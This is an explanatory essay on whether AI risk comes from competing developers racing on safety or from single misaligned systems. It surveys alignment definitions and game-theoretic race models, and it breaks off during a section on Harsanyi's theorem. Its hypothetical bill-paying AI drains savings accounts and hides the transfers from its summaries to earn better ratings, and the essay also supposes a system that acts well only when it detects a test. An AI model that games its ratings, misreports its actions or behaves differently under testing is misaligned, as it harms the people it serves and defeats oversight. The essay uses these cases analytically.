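# Are misaligned incentives in AI development a problem of many competing agents or of single AI systems?

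## What are the two models, and what does each mean by alignment?

AI alignment is research on how to get artificial intelligence (AI) systems to do what people want. Most of its literature studies one system at a time, along with the person or organisation it serves. A second literature borrows from economics and game theory to study several actors at once: companies and states that compete to develop AI, and deployed AI systems that interact with one another. Writers in both literatures worry about misaligned incentives but mean different things by the phrase. The first group worries that training could leave a system with aims that differ from its owner's. The second worries that the owners' separate interests could lead to a result that is bad for the public or even for the owners themselves, which can happen even if every system serves its owner faithfully.

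A single-system model places the risk in the gap between one AI system and the people it should serve, while a multi-agent model places it in how several actors respond to one another. The same event often fits both.

### One early release, described twice

Suppose two companies are each about to release an AI system that manages household bills. It reads a customer's post, pays the invoices and moves money between accounts. At both companies, the engineers want four more months of testing and the directors want to give it to them. But each board expects the other company to release in March, and expects customers to stay with whichever product they try first, so both companies release in March. In May, one of the systems begins to drain savings accounts to cover bills. It leaves the transfers out of its monthly summaries because summaries without unpleasant surprises earned higher ratings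 in training. Some customers lose money, and so do landlords and shopkeepers when later payments bounce.

Critch and Krueger (2020) describe two hypothetical teams in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a survey of research that might lower the risk of human extinction from AI. Each team hopes to gain wealth or power by having the more successful system. Both may fully understand the safety problem and still move resources away from it because each fears the other will get ahead.

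On the single-system model, the problem is that training produced a system that collects good ratings, when the company wanted one that pays bills with the customer's knowledge. If the system had been trying to do what the company wanted, a March release would probably have done no harm, whatever the rival planned. The remedies are better training and better tests. On the multi-agent model, the problem is that the release came too early. Both companies suspected that they had tested too little, and either would have waited if it could have counted on the other to wait. The remedies are agreements between the companies, or rules that bind them both.

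A *principal* is the person or organisation on whose behalf an AI system acts. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) draws on two older traditions that use the term: the common law of agency, in which an agent acts on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the economic theory of delegation. Both address the problem that the principal often knows less than the agent about what the agent is doing, has to leave it some discretion, and cannot be certain of its loyalty. In Kolt's example, a user tells an AI agent to turn an investment of $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction leaves open whether the agent may use any platform it likes, whether it must report back, and whether it may hand parts of the work to other agents. The bill-paying case already has two possible principals, the company and the customer, whose wishes happen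 to agree.

*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) points out a difference between human and artificial agents. In the economic theory, the agent's goals are given and the problem is to find pay or penalties that will steer the agent anyway, while the developer of an AI system has to set its goals.

The *alignment tax* is the speed, money or capability that a developer gives up to make its system safe; in the example it is four months. A *coordination failure* is an outcome that all the parties like less than another they could have reached together. The example is one, because both companies would have preferred two releases in July to two in March. An *externality* is a harm or benefit to people who had no part in the decision, such as the landlords whose payments bounced. Coordination failures and externalities often occur together, but they need different remedies. An agreement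 to wait until July would end the companies' coordination failure, but they could also agree to drop the tests that protect only landlords, which would suit them both and make the externality worse.

### Two senses of "multi-agent" and two of "single-system"

"Multi-agent" covers two situations that people easily confuse. The first is competition among AI developers, where the agents are companies, laboratories or states competing over AI systems. This competition becomes a *race* when a developer can gain ground on its rivals by spending less on safety. The second is interaction among AI systems already in use. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) covers only the second. It excludes any risk that could arise in much the same way with a single system, and notes that some earlier work on competitive pressure mostly concerned firms and states.

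One of their experiments shows that the second situation requires little rivalry. They trained one copy of the language model GPT-3.5 on American driving conventions, which have drivers yield to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian conventions, which have them yield to the left. The specialised models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. Each specialised model followed the rule its trainers had taught it, and neither stood to gain from blocking the road. Slowing the race between developers would not settle which side drivers should yield to. The experimenters built in the clash on purpose, so the figures don't show how often such failures would happen in traffic.

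"Single-system" also has two meanings. The system is usually one AI model, but some writers treat a whole company or industry as a single optimiser, meaning something that pushes the world towards a goal such as profit, whatever its individual members would prefer. Grietzer (2024), writing for the AI Objectives Institute, a research organisation, reports that its late founder Peter Eckersley saw the risks of intelligent optimisation in AI as a radical extension of risks that market failures and misaligned corporations already pose. Someone who takes this view can say that the misaligned system in the bill-paying case is the market, which causes early release by rewarding it. They would then be using the vocabulary of the single-system model to describe competition among several actors. Grietzer is wary of going as far as to speak of an "institutional alignment problem", because the phrase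 suggests that a good institution is one that gets people to carry out some goal fixed in advance.

### The main definitions, from 2018 to 2022

The narrowest standard definition comes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (Christiano, 2018) calls an AI system A aligned with an operator H, whom economists would call the principal, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". The definition covers A's motive but not its knowledge or ability. If A believes that H likes apples and goes out to buy some, A is aligned even if H prefers oranges. An aligned system can misread an instruction, overlook a side effect, or even build an unaligned AI system while trying to build an aligned one.

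Christiano accepts that a broader definition would be defensible, but he prefers his own because a broader one would include problems that he considers much less urgent and that probably call for quite different techniques. He also calls his own definition extremely imprecise, because what a person wants is hard to state and it is unclear what "trying" means for a machine. We can't simply infer a system's motive from the objective its developers trained it on, just as we can't infer that people are motivated to maximise their reproductive fitness from the fact that evolution selected for it.

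If the bill-paying system drained the savings accounts because it mistakenly believed customers wanted this, it was aligned but incompetent, whereas if it was pursuing ratings, as the gaps in its summaries suggest, it was misaligned. The distinction is harder to apply when a system infers its principal's wishes from the principal's behaviour. If it uses a bad theory of how people behave, its picture of those wishes can bear little relation to the real ones. Whether such a system is still trying to do what the principal wants depends a good deal on how one describes the program.

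By December 2021, in an interview for the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano was using the more specific name "intent alignment". His stock example of failure was an AI system that wants paperclips while humanity wants human flourishing. This example compares the AI's goal with humanity's instead of the operator's. The change doesn't affect the paperclip case, since no operator wants a world full of paperclips either, but it matters a great deal when one company's wishes differ from everybody else's.

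Critch and Krueger use "alignment" more loosely, to mean that a system behaves well according to the values of some other entity, which may be a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. Their more lasting contribution is a grid that sorts cases by the number of human stakeholders and the number of AI systems they delegate work to. The examples below extend the bill-paying case.

| | One AI system | Several AI systems |
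|---|---|---|
| **One human stakeholder** | *Single/single:* a company runs one bill-paying system | *Single/multi:* the company runs a fleet of them, which share a payment network |
| **Several human stakeholders** | *Multi/single:* the company, a bank and a regulator share control of one system | *Multi/multi:* tenants' systems negotiate with landlords' systems |

It is not always clear which cell a case belongs in. A company counts as one stakeholder only if it is united enough for an AI system to model it as a single person, and Critch and Krueger leave open when that is true. On the machine side, they count units as separate systems when much more information flows within each unit than between them. They advise against treating such a group as one agent because that hides the work of balancing each unit's autonomy against the functioning of the whole.

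Critch and Krueger judged that much of the technical research on catastrophic risk had focused on the single/single case, and they doubted that the world would stay there. Once one person can hand important work to one powerful system, outsiders will want a share in its control, and its creators may disagree about how to use it. The creators will also have reason to sell copies, and rival groups will have reason to build their own. Critch and Krueger present both sides of the argument over whether this calls for technical preparation. The optimist expects people to coordinate by ordinary political means, as they did in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which banned ozone-destroying chemicals 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. The pessimist points to the stock market "flash crash" of May 2010, which arose from trading algorithms that competing owners were running. Critch and Krueger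 do not claim to know which will prove right, and recommend preparation as a precaution.

The grid has no cell for the race between developers. Critch and Krueger treat races separately, as a social condition that makes dangerous releases more likely. They expect that shared oversight of AI systems by many stakeholders would weaken the incentive to race.

Korinek and Balwit distinguish two kinds of alignment by whose goals count. *Direct alignment* means that a system pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, whatever harm it does to others. *Social alignment* means that it pursues goals consistent with those of society, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. Direct alignment is close to Christiano's notion but slightly broader. Korinek and Balwit count a failure to convey the goal as a failure of direct alignment, so a system that buys apples when it should have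 bought oranges is not directly aligned.

Their best example is about Mark, who builds a recommendation model to keep people engaged on a social network. The model succeeds, and political polarisation rises. The example has two versions, which differ in Mark's reaction but not in the software or its effect on the public. In the first, he finds out and carries on. The model did what he wanted, so direct alignment is intact, but social alignment has failed. In the second, the news dismays him. He had given the model too narrow a goal, so the polarisation is also a failure of direct alignment.

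What society wants is harder to establish than what Mark wants. Korinek and Balwit cite the economist Kenneth Arrow, who showed in 1950 that no general method short of dictatorship will turn individual preferences into a complete and rational social ranking. They therefore require a socially aligned system to respect only the partial ranking on which people broadly agree, for instance that it is good to save lives. When one of two rival corporations improves its AI system and takes market share from the other, the loser bears a large cost. Society generally accepts such costs so long as consumers benefit and the firms keep to the law, so the system may still count as socially aligned. Social alignment also depends on the size of the group considered. A system can be aligned with a whole country but misaligned with the world, as may happen when countries compete for military advantage.

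### How the dispute becomes verbal

Two people could agree on every fact about the bill-paying case and still disagree about whether it was an alignment failure, because they may use the term for different problems. Grietzer lists six problems that are each called "the Alignment Problem" by someone in the field. They range from preventing a takeover by AI agents, through making systems reliable at the tasks their users specify, to ensuring that AI has good long-run effects on society. A drained savings account is almost certainly an alignment failure in the last sense but not in the first.

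If every harmful outcome counts as misalignment, the single-system model can never be wrong. Critch and Krueger take many-actor causes very seriously, but their definitions come close to this. They define an "AI system" as any collection of one or more automated decision-making units, whether or not the units cooperate. When a system is so powerful that nobody could stop its effects on the Earth, they call it misaligned if humanity could not survive its deployment. Under these definitions, an economy of competing automated companies that uses up what people need to live is one misaligned AI system, even though nobody designed it as a whole. The definitions suit a survey of routes to extinction, but they cannot help anyone decide whether to work on the companies' software or on the terms of their competition.

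If alignment instead means only obedience to a principal, it cannot cover externalities, and the claim that alignment is insufficient for safety becomes partly true by definition. Mark's contented version of the recommendation model then counts as an alignment success, as does each company in Critch's later "production web", a scenario in which obedient automated companies together do great damage. Hammond and colleagues call this reading "thin" and say that it has become the more dominant one. The "thick" reading, found in earlier authors and some current ones, adds that what the system does must be good or beneficial. Hammond and colleagues use the thin sense when they argue that alignment is not enough. As part of that argument, they also hold that capable, aligned agents may reach disastrous outcomes even when the agents' objectives are very similar, a claim that does not follow from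 the definition.

The thin sense is more useful for comparing the two models because it allows either to be wrong. *Alignment* on its own will therefore mean the degree to which a system tries to do what its principal wants, and *social alignment* the degree to which its effects suit everyone affected. Calling a system simply "aligned" or "misaligned" would hide the fact that it may follow nearly all of its principal's wishes and depart from them only under pressure. Großmann argues that misalignment cannot be inferred from outcomes alone, so evidence for alignment in the thin sense has to concern what the system was trying to do.

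### A test: which change would have prevented the harm?

We can tell which model explains a given harm by asking which of two changes would have prevented it, not by refining the definitions. The first change keeps the companies, their rivalry and the March date, but puts in a system that tries to do what its principal wants. The second keeps the original engineers and methods, but removes the rival or binds both companies to July. If only the first change would have prevented the harm, the single-system model explains it. If only the second would have, the multi-agent model explains it. If either would have been enough, both models are right about the cause, and the remaining argument is about which change is cheaper or more likely to happen.

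The bill-paying case belongs to this last kind if four more months of testing would have exposed the hidden transfers. With small changes, it would belong to another. If the system had behaved well whenever it could detect a test, a July release would have ended the same way as the March release, and only a different system would have helped. Or suppose the system did exactly what its company asked, which was to pay landlords as late as the law allows, because the company's rival did so and used the interest to cut its prices. Neither board likes the practice, and each would give it up if the other did. A better-aligned system would only delay the payments more reliably, so the competition itself has to change.

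Mark's recommendation model is an awkward case for both sides. In Korinek and Balwit's story, Mark has no rival and carries on because he wants engagement, so neither a more obedient AI nor less competition would help. Addressing the problem would require changing what Mark wants or what the law lets him do. Externalities can arise without competition, so evidence that AI systems harm the public does not by itself support an explanation based on competition.

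The test should compare only changes that somebody could actually have made, since a perfect system or a perfect treaty would prevent almost anything. The two changes can also work through each other. Critch and Krueger draw a causal diagram in which the release of a misaligned system is one step from extinction and an unsafe race is two steps away, because the race does its damage by making such a release more likely. Ending the race would then help by improving the systems. Conversely, Grietzer observes that an AI system must be at least minimally controllable before it can serve a corporation's profit motive, so scenarios with obedient systems in ruthless competition are possible only if the single-system problem is already partly solved. Technical work can also remove the danger from a race without slowing it. If researchers eliminated the alignment tax, a developer in a hurry would have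 no reason to skip the safety work.

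## How can competition lead developers to take risks that none of them wants?

Both companies in the bill-paying case released in March, although both would have preferred July. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has two standard explanations for such an outcome, each requiring a different remedy.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

In the tables below, company A chooses a row and company B chooses a column. The numbers rank the results for each company, with A's number first, and higher numbers are better.

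| *Prisoner's dilemma* | B waits until July | B releases in March |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits until July** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A releases in March** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

| *Stag hunt* | B waits until July | B releases in March |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits until July** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A releases in March** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

The tables are the same except that the 3s and 4s are swapped. In the prisoner's dilemma, A does better by releasing in March whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B waits, and 2 instead of 0 if B releases. The same is true for B, so both release and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by waiting.

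The stag hunt is named for two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, though either can catch a hare alone. In this game, A should still release if B releases, but it should wait if B waits. The game therefore has two *Nash equilibria*, combinations of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. In one, both companies wait, and in the other, both release. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is for both to release.

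The remedy depends on whether a developer would stay safe if it trusted its rivals to. In the stag hunt, A should wait if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to wait, so inspections or a believable promise could be enough. In the prisoner's dilemma, A would release even if it were certain that B would wait, so only something that changes the payoffs, such as a fine or an enforceable contract, would help. The bill-paying companies were in a stag hunt, because either would have waited if it had trusted the other to. If their boards had cared a little more about signing up customers first, they would have been in a prisoner's dilemma.

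It is hard to tell from developers' statements which of the two games they are playing. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) note that in January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both spoke in favour of a pause if every competitor paused too. They infer that each firm would prefer to slow down only if its rivals did the same. But players in a prisoner's dilemma would also support a joint pause, since each would get 3 instead of 2. The games differ in what a developer would do once its rivals had stopped.

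### Racing to the Precipice

Much of the later modelling builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). The paper models *n* teams competing to build the first true AI, which it assumes will be extremely powerful. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' precautions make no difference, because nobody runs their systems.

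The maximum capability, μ, determines how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. If μ is 10, a team that drops every precaution gains one point, while teams' capabilities can differ by up to ten. If μ is 0.5, that one point outweighs any possible difference in capability.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the *enmity* between teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who builds the AI, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Enmity need not involve dislike. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which applies the same kind of model to companies, points out that a firm may prefer a rival's win to a disaster because being first is not worth much, or because a disaster would damage the economy it depends on.

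Armstrong and colleagues work out the equilibrium under three assumptions about what teams know. In the simplest, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. They considered this close to the state of AI research at the time, since organisations knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. Every team then chooses the same safety level and has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety slightly becomes more likely to win, but it also makes disaster more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway. The two effects balance at *s* = μ/(*en*), and if that figure is above 1, every team chooses full safety.

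When each team knows only its own capability, strong teams take more precautions and weak ones take more risks. When all capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, and its safety level, *s*, depends on its lead over the second team, Δ. The second team can overtake only by cutting its own safety level to just below *s* − Δ, which is then also its chance of a successful project. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is the share of a successful project's value that a team loses when a rival wins. Overtaking isn't worth the risk as long as *s* is no higher than Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses that level and takes fewer precautions when its lead is narrower.

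Putting numbers into their formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity *e* | Importance of skill μ | No capabilities known | Each team knows its own | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The danger falls in every case when teams feel less enmity or when skill matters more. Adding teams usually increases the danger, but can reduce it when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. For example, with *e* = 0.5 and μ = 5, the chance of disaster is about 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

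Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the danger is lowest when no team knows anything about any team's capabilities, including its own. If teams do have information, whether it is safer for them to know only their own capabilities or everyone's depends on the other conditions. Making capabilities public lowers the chance of disaster from 56% to 42% in the second row of the table, but raises it from 33% to 42% in the third.

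They advise encouraging teams to merge, building trust between them, and favouring technical approaches in which taking risks gains little. They also suggest that teams keep some knowledge private when enmity or the importance of skill is high, though they add that secrecy can make agreements harder to reach.

### Two factors of one product

The following example is an illustration made for this text. It simplifies the case in which nobody knows any capabilities, with two developers and with an alignment tax *t* in place of μ (*t* equals 2/μ). Each developer chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The chance that developer *i* beats developer *j* is

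P = 1/2 − (*t*/2)(*s_i* − *s_j*).

The winner's system is safe with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. As before, a safe win is worth 1, a rival's safe win 1 − *e* and a disaster 0. Developer *i* can therefore expect

P × *s_i* + (1 − P) × (1 − *e*) × *s_j*.

If developer *i* raises its safety slightly, its wins become more valuable at a rate of P. It also loses chances of winning at a rate of *t*/2, and each of these costs it the difference between its own expected win, *s_i*, and what it gets if its rival wins, (1 − *e*)*s_j*. Its best choice is where the gain equals the loss:

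P = (*t*/2) × [*s_i* − (1 − *e*)*s_j*].

The developers are in identical positions, so they choose the same level *s*. P is then 1/2 and the bracket reduces to *es*, which gives 1/2 = (*t*/2)*es*, or *s* = 1/(*te*). Since safety cannot exceed 1, the equilibrium is

*s\** = min(1, 1/(*t* × *e*)).

With *t* = 2 and *e* = 1, safety is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. Each developer's expected payoff is 0.25, but it would be 0.5 if both chose full safety.

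With these values, a developer's best reply to a rival at safety level *s* is a safety level of 1/4 + *s*/2. If both developers begin at full safety, the first can raise its expected payoff from 0.5 to about 0.56 by dropping its safety level to 0.75. The second then does best by dropping to 0.625, the first responds by dropping to about 0.56, and they continue downwards until both reach 0.5. This is a prisoner's dilemma, since a developer would cut its precautions even if it knew its rival would keep all of its own.

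Halving either *t* or *e* brings safety to 1. Technical researchers who follow the single-system model mostly try to lower *t*. The multi-agent model recommends treaties, mergers and profit-sharing agreements, which mostly lower *e*. Each model therefore describes one factor of the same product. By the test in the previous section, both are right about the cause of the disaster, because halving either factor would have prevented it. If *t* were 4 instead of 2, halving one factor would raise safety only from 0.25 to 0.5, and the developers would need to halve both to reach 1.

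The division of labour isn't exact, because the tax *t* depends both on how long safety work takes and on how much a delay hurts a developer's chance of winning. A rule that held both companies to a July release would lower *t* without any new technique. The formula also leaves out the possibility that developers would respond to a lower *t* by building more dangerous systems.

### What changes when luck matters or rivals can respond

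Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) add luck. Two states compete in their model, and a parameter called *decisiveness* determines how much a lead improves a state's chance of winning. A state whose score is half a point higher wins about 62% of the time when decisiveness is 1 and over 99% of the time when it is 10. In this model, higher decisiveness usually makes the race more dangerous.

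Allowing for luck also changes the conclusion about how information affects safety. When two states learn each other's capabilities, they may relax because they are far apart, or cut their precautions drastically because they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the relaxing effect is stronger unless decisiveness is high, so most races are safer when capabilities are public than when each state knows only its own. Fear of a rival whose progress is unknown can be a powerful motive. They quote Albert Einstein, who said after the Second World War that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

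All of these players choose only once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change their speed at any moment, to anything from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances at a steady pace that the firms don't control. Whenever the more advanced firm's technology is ahead of safety research, a disaster may occur that permanently ends both firms' profits. The firms can race, or they can pace themselves so that neither gets ahead of safety research.

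The outcome depends on the *effective hazard*, which summarises how dangerous it is to race. Safety research moves at a fraction *g* of the firms' full speed. A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own technology advances and shrinks at rate β as its rival's does. If the effective hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain permanent pacing and don't want to, because each expects more profit from a joint race. If it is between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria, as in a stag hunt. Above (1 − *g*)α, racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did.

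In one of the paper's numerical examples, α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is 1/2, so the two hazard levels are 0.5 and 1. If safety research sped up to *g* = 3/4, they would fall to 0.25 and 0.5. Two firms facing a constant hazard of 0.6 would then move from a stag hunt to a game in which racing is not an equilibrium. Technical work can therefore change which game developers are playing as well as how safe each system is. But if the hazard rises steadily as the technology moves ahead of safety research, even very fast safety research does not rule out a race. And if safety research starts far enough behind, the leading firm may race forever, even where pacing would be an equilibrium if safety research started less far behind.

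Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress. This seems to contradict the earlier warning about information, but the two results differ in what firms can do with what they learn. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a team that learns about its rivals can use the knowledge only to decide how far to cut its own safety. If firms can keep adjusting, each can notice that its rival has sped up and respond before the rival has a large lead. The case for openness is therefore much stronger if developers can still change course late in the race.

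Openness does not help much without trust. *Racing to Ruin* models firms that can never restart once they stop, and each firm suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. If trust is low, the firms race until disaster is certain. If trust is intermediate, they may stop at once or race to disaster, and if it is high, two rational firms almost always stop. Faster detection can make things worse at first, because each firm is tempted to wait for the other to stop first.

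### When caution is the wrong choice

In *To regulate or not* (2019), Han, Pereira and colleagues challenge the assumption that a race always calls for more safety. They use evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy whoever is earning more instead of calculating the best reply. Simulated developers compete in races of many rounds. Some always follow safety precautions, some never do, and others start safely and then copy their rival's last move. Developers who ignore precautions work faster by a factor *v*, but may suffer a setback that wipes out their earnings. They may also lose a round's revenue if they are caught.

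In a short race with a large prize, the outcome depends on *v* and the probability of a setback. If developers who skip precautions work 1.5 times as fast, there are three ranges:

| Probability of a setback | What suits the developers as a group | What they end up doing |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Skipping precautions | Skipping precautions |
| 33% to 78% | Following precautions | Skipping precautions |
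| Above 78% | Following precautions | Following precautions |

In general, the middle range runs from 1 − 1/*v* to 1 − 1/(3*v*). Han and colleagues call this range the dilemma zone and recommend that regulators enforce safety only there. It widens as more teams join, because one unsafe team is enough to win the prize.

The dilemma zone contains both of the games described earlier. If we ignore the small payoffs along the way and count the result for each of two safe developers as 1, a developer who skips precautions while its rival stays safe can expect 1.5 at a 50% risk of a setback. This makes the race a prisoner's dilemma. At a 70% risk it can expect only 0.9, so it would stay safe if it trusted its rival to do the same, as in a stag hunt. But it would have to be more than 80% sure that its rival would stay safe, and developers who copy more successful ones tend to end up in the equilibrium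 where everyone skips precautions. The race changes from one game to the other at a risk of about 67%. Developers who copy their rival's last move don't shift these boundaries, because by the time they respond they have already fallen behind in a race that rewards only speed.

In a long race, steady revenue matters more than the final prize, and safe developers do better. Han and colleagues find that if setbacks are also fairly unlikely, developers may be more cautious than is good for them collectively, and relaxing monitoring would raise welfare. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), which summarises later work with the model, adds that indiscriminate sanctions can hold back beneficial innovation even in a short race.

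"Welfare" here means the developers' average earnings. Setbacks fall on the developer who took the risk or, in an extended version, on everyone in the race, but never on outsiders. In the bill-paying case, the losses of landlords whose payments bounced would not count. The argument for relaxing precautions is therefore sound for a technology whose accidents hurt only its makers, but much weaker for AI.

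Competition can also make developers too slow. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms may deploy too early to gain the advantage of being first, or hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments. Early deployment becomes more likely when their technologies are closely correlated.

### Racing at a loss, and the value of going first

A developer may join a race that it expects to make everyone worse off, including itself. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of mental work at or above human level. As the number of firms grows, each spends a larger share of its resources on speed. Beyond a critical market size, the firms keep racing even though reaching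 AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explained in a UChicago News interview, *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

The same article reports that a firm can sometimes improve matters by committing itself to caution, because its rivals respond by slowing down. In the two-developer example with *t* = 2 and *e* = 1, suppose that one developer can bind itself to a safety level before the other chooses. Its best choice is 0.75, to which the other responds with 0.625. The chance of disaster falls from 50% to about 33%. The first developer's expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.28 and the second's to 0.39. Because the second developer gains more, each would prefer the other to make the commitment.

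People seem to respond to their rivals in roughly this way, at least in a laboratory game. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), human players based their choices partly on their opponent's previous move, and those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. This supports the models of these incentives, although the players were not running companies.

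### What the models assume

Most of these models assume that developers know the payoffs, including the probability of disaster. In practice, they may disagree about which game they are in. In the short race with *v* = 1.5, a developer who estimates a 20% risk of a setback thinks that skipping precautions suits everyone. One who estimates 50% sees a prisoner's dilemma, and one who estimates 90% has little reason to skip precautions.

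Modellers disagree as well. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes two states that each choose whether to pause work on superintelligence, and argues that self-interest could lead them to a moratorium. A model from RAND, an American policy research organisation, suggests that incentives will continue to favour faster development. Both conclusions depend on how the advantage of winning compares with the danger, which game theory cannot estimate.

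The models also treat each developer as a single decision-maker. In the bill-paying case, the engineers and directors wanted more testing, but their boards overruled them. If the engineers and directors had been able to block the release, the result might have been different even with the same rivalry between the companies and the same software.

The assumption that one developer takes the whole prize is just as important. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, a 2026 review, observes that existing models focus largely on winner-takes-all races and arms races, and that AI development need not follow either pattern. It mentions shared safety benchmarks and joint testing as ways laboratories could cooperate instead. If several developers can make a good profit, the one that comes second loses less, which means a lower *e* in the two-developer example. But more than one system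 would then be in use, so the losers' precautions would matter too. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a race becomes more dangerous as the eventual loser's influence on safety grows relative to the winner's.

A race to cut precautions also requires that safety work slow a developer down. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) specifies that safety work can add some speed, as long as it adds less than other uses of the money would. If customers refuse to buy unreliable systems, however, a developer might get ahead by testing more, and *t* would be zero or negative.

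Finally, *Racing to the Precipice* and the two-developer example assume that a developer can remove all the risk if it chooses to take enough precautions. Suppose instead that the best available methods could make a system safe only 60% of the time. Even with no enmity between developers, the chance of disaster would be at least 40%, because some developer always launches a system in both models. The firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* can avoid this by waiting for safety research to catch up. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also takes the speed at which players learn about safety as given, and lists this among its limitations. If developers don't know how to make a single system safe, an agreement to slow down helps only if researchers use the extra time to find out.

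## Can a competing industry be modelled as one misaligned system?

The models in the previous section treat developers as separate players with their own aims. If a whole market is instead a single optimiser with the wrong goal, then a race between developers is a misaligned system, and the multi-agent model is a special case of the single-system model.

### Companies as slow AI

Kuipers (2012) saw very little risk of robots taking over the world, but pointed out that people already share the world with artificial agents, namely corporations. The idea reached a wider public in December 2017, when the science fiction writers Ted Chiang and Charles Stross each presented a version of it.

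*Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (Chiang, 2017) begins with Elon Musk's example of an AI system that is told to pick strawberries and ends up covering the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang used to find it odd that a machine clever enough to do this could not step back and ask whether it was a good idea. He then decided that corporations are already such machines. The people who run them are presumably capable of stepping back, but capitalism doesn't reward them for it and pushes them to replace their own judgement of what is good with whatever the market decides. Chiang finds it ironic that people hope to align AI systems with human goals when society did nothing to align Facebook's and Amazon's goals with the public good.

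Stross (2018), in the talk *Dude, you broke the future!*, calls corporations "very old, very slow AIs". He argues that companies with very different official purposes pursue the same intermediate goal, because each must bring in revenue or go bust. In his main example, car makers alone are not pure maximisers, but together with oil companies, road builders and accident insurers they form an ecosystem that acts like one. This ecosystem kills about one and a quarter million people a year in road accidents as a side effect of selling cars. Regulators have made cars much safer, but industries often capture their regulators, and some technologies change too fast for regulators to keep up.

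The best-known reply to Chiang is *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander on his blog Slate Star Codex. Alexander accepts that companies and future AI systems are both non-human optimisers. Facebook, for example, consists of people who know that others value their offline friendships, yet it has no incentive to act on that knowledge. He objects to the claim that fear of AI is merely capitalists' fear of themselves. Fusion power plants resemble stars, he points out, but that doesn't mean nobody will ever build one. Some of his readers answered that Chiang was really writing about capitalism. Chiang does deny that the fears reflect a real threat, so Alexander's objection addresses a claim Chiang made, but the claim about companies could be true even if Chiang is wrong about AI.

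Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, disputes the comparison between companies and superintelligent AI. Boeing can design a better airliner than any one of its engineers could, but a company the size of Microsoft could not have beaten the world Go champion in 2010, because it could do little better than send its strongest player. A company's staff also have different goals. For example, an executive may give up profit for the company because he fears being held personally liable. As a result, a company's choices do not amount to consistently maximising one quantity. Stross similarly concedes that existing companies have several agendas at once, including the wishes of whoever is currently in charge.

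The point about Go matters less here than the point about divided staff, since even a weak optimiser can have the wrong goal. Arbital also lists rival companies among the checks on a company. In a race, rivals have the opposite effect, so an industry could behave more like a single-minded optimiser than any of its members do. Whether it does is partly a mathematical question.

### When a group has one objective

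Economists represent a person's preferences by a *utility function*, which gives each outcome a number. A person who follows the standard rules of rational choice values a gamble at the average of these numbers, weighted by their probabilities. In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about groups of such people. Suppose that the group also ranks gambles in this way, using the same probabilities, and that it respects the *Pareto condition*, which means that it never goes against a preference its members all share and is indifferent whenever they all are. Then the group's choices maximise a weighted sum of its members' utilities. For two members, the sum is

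*w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂.

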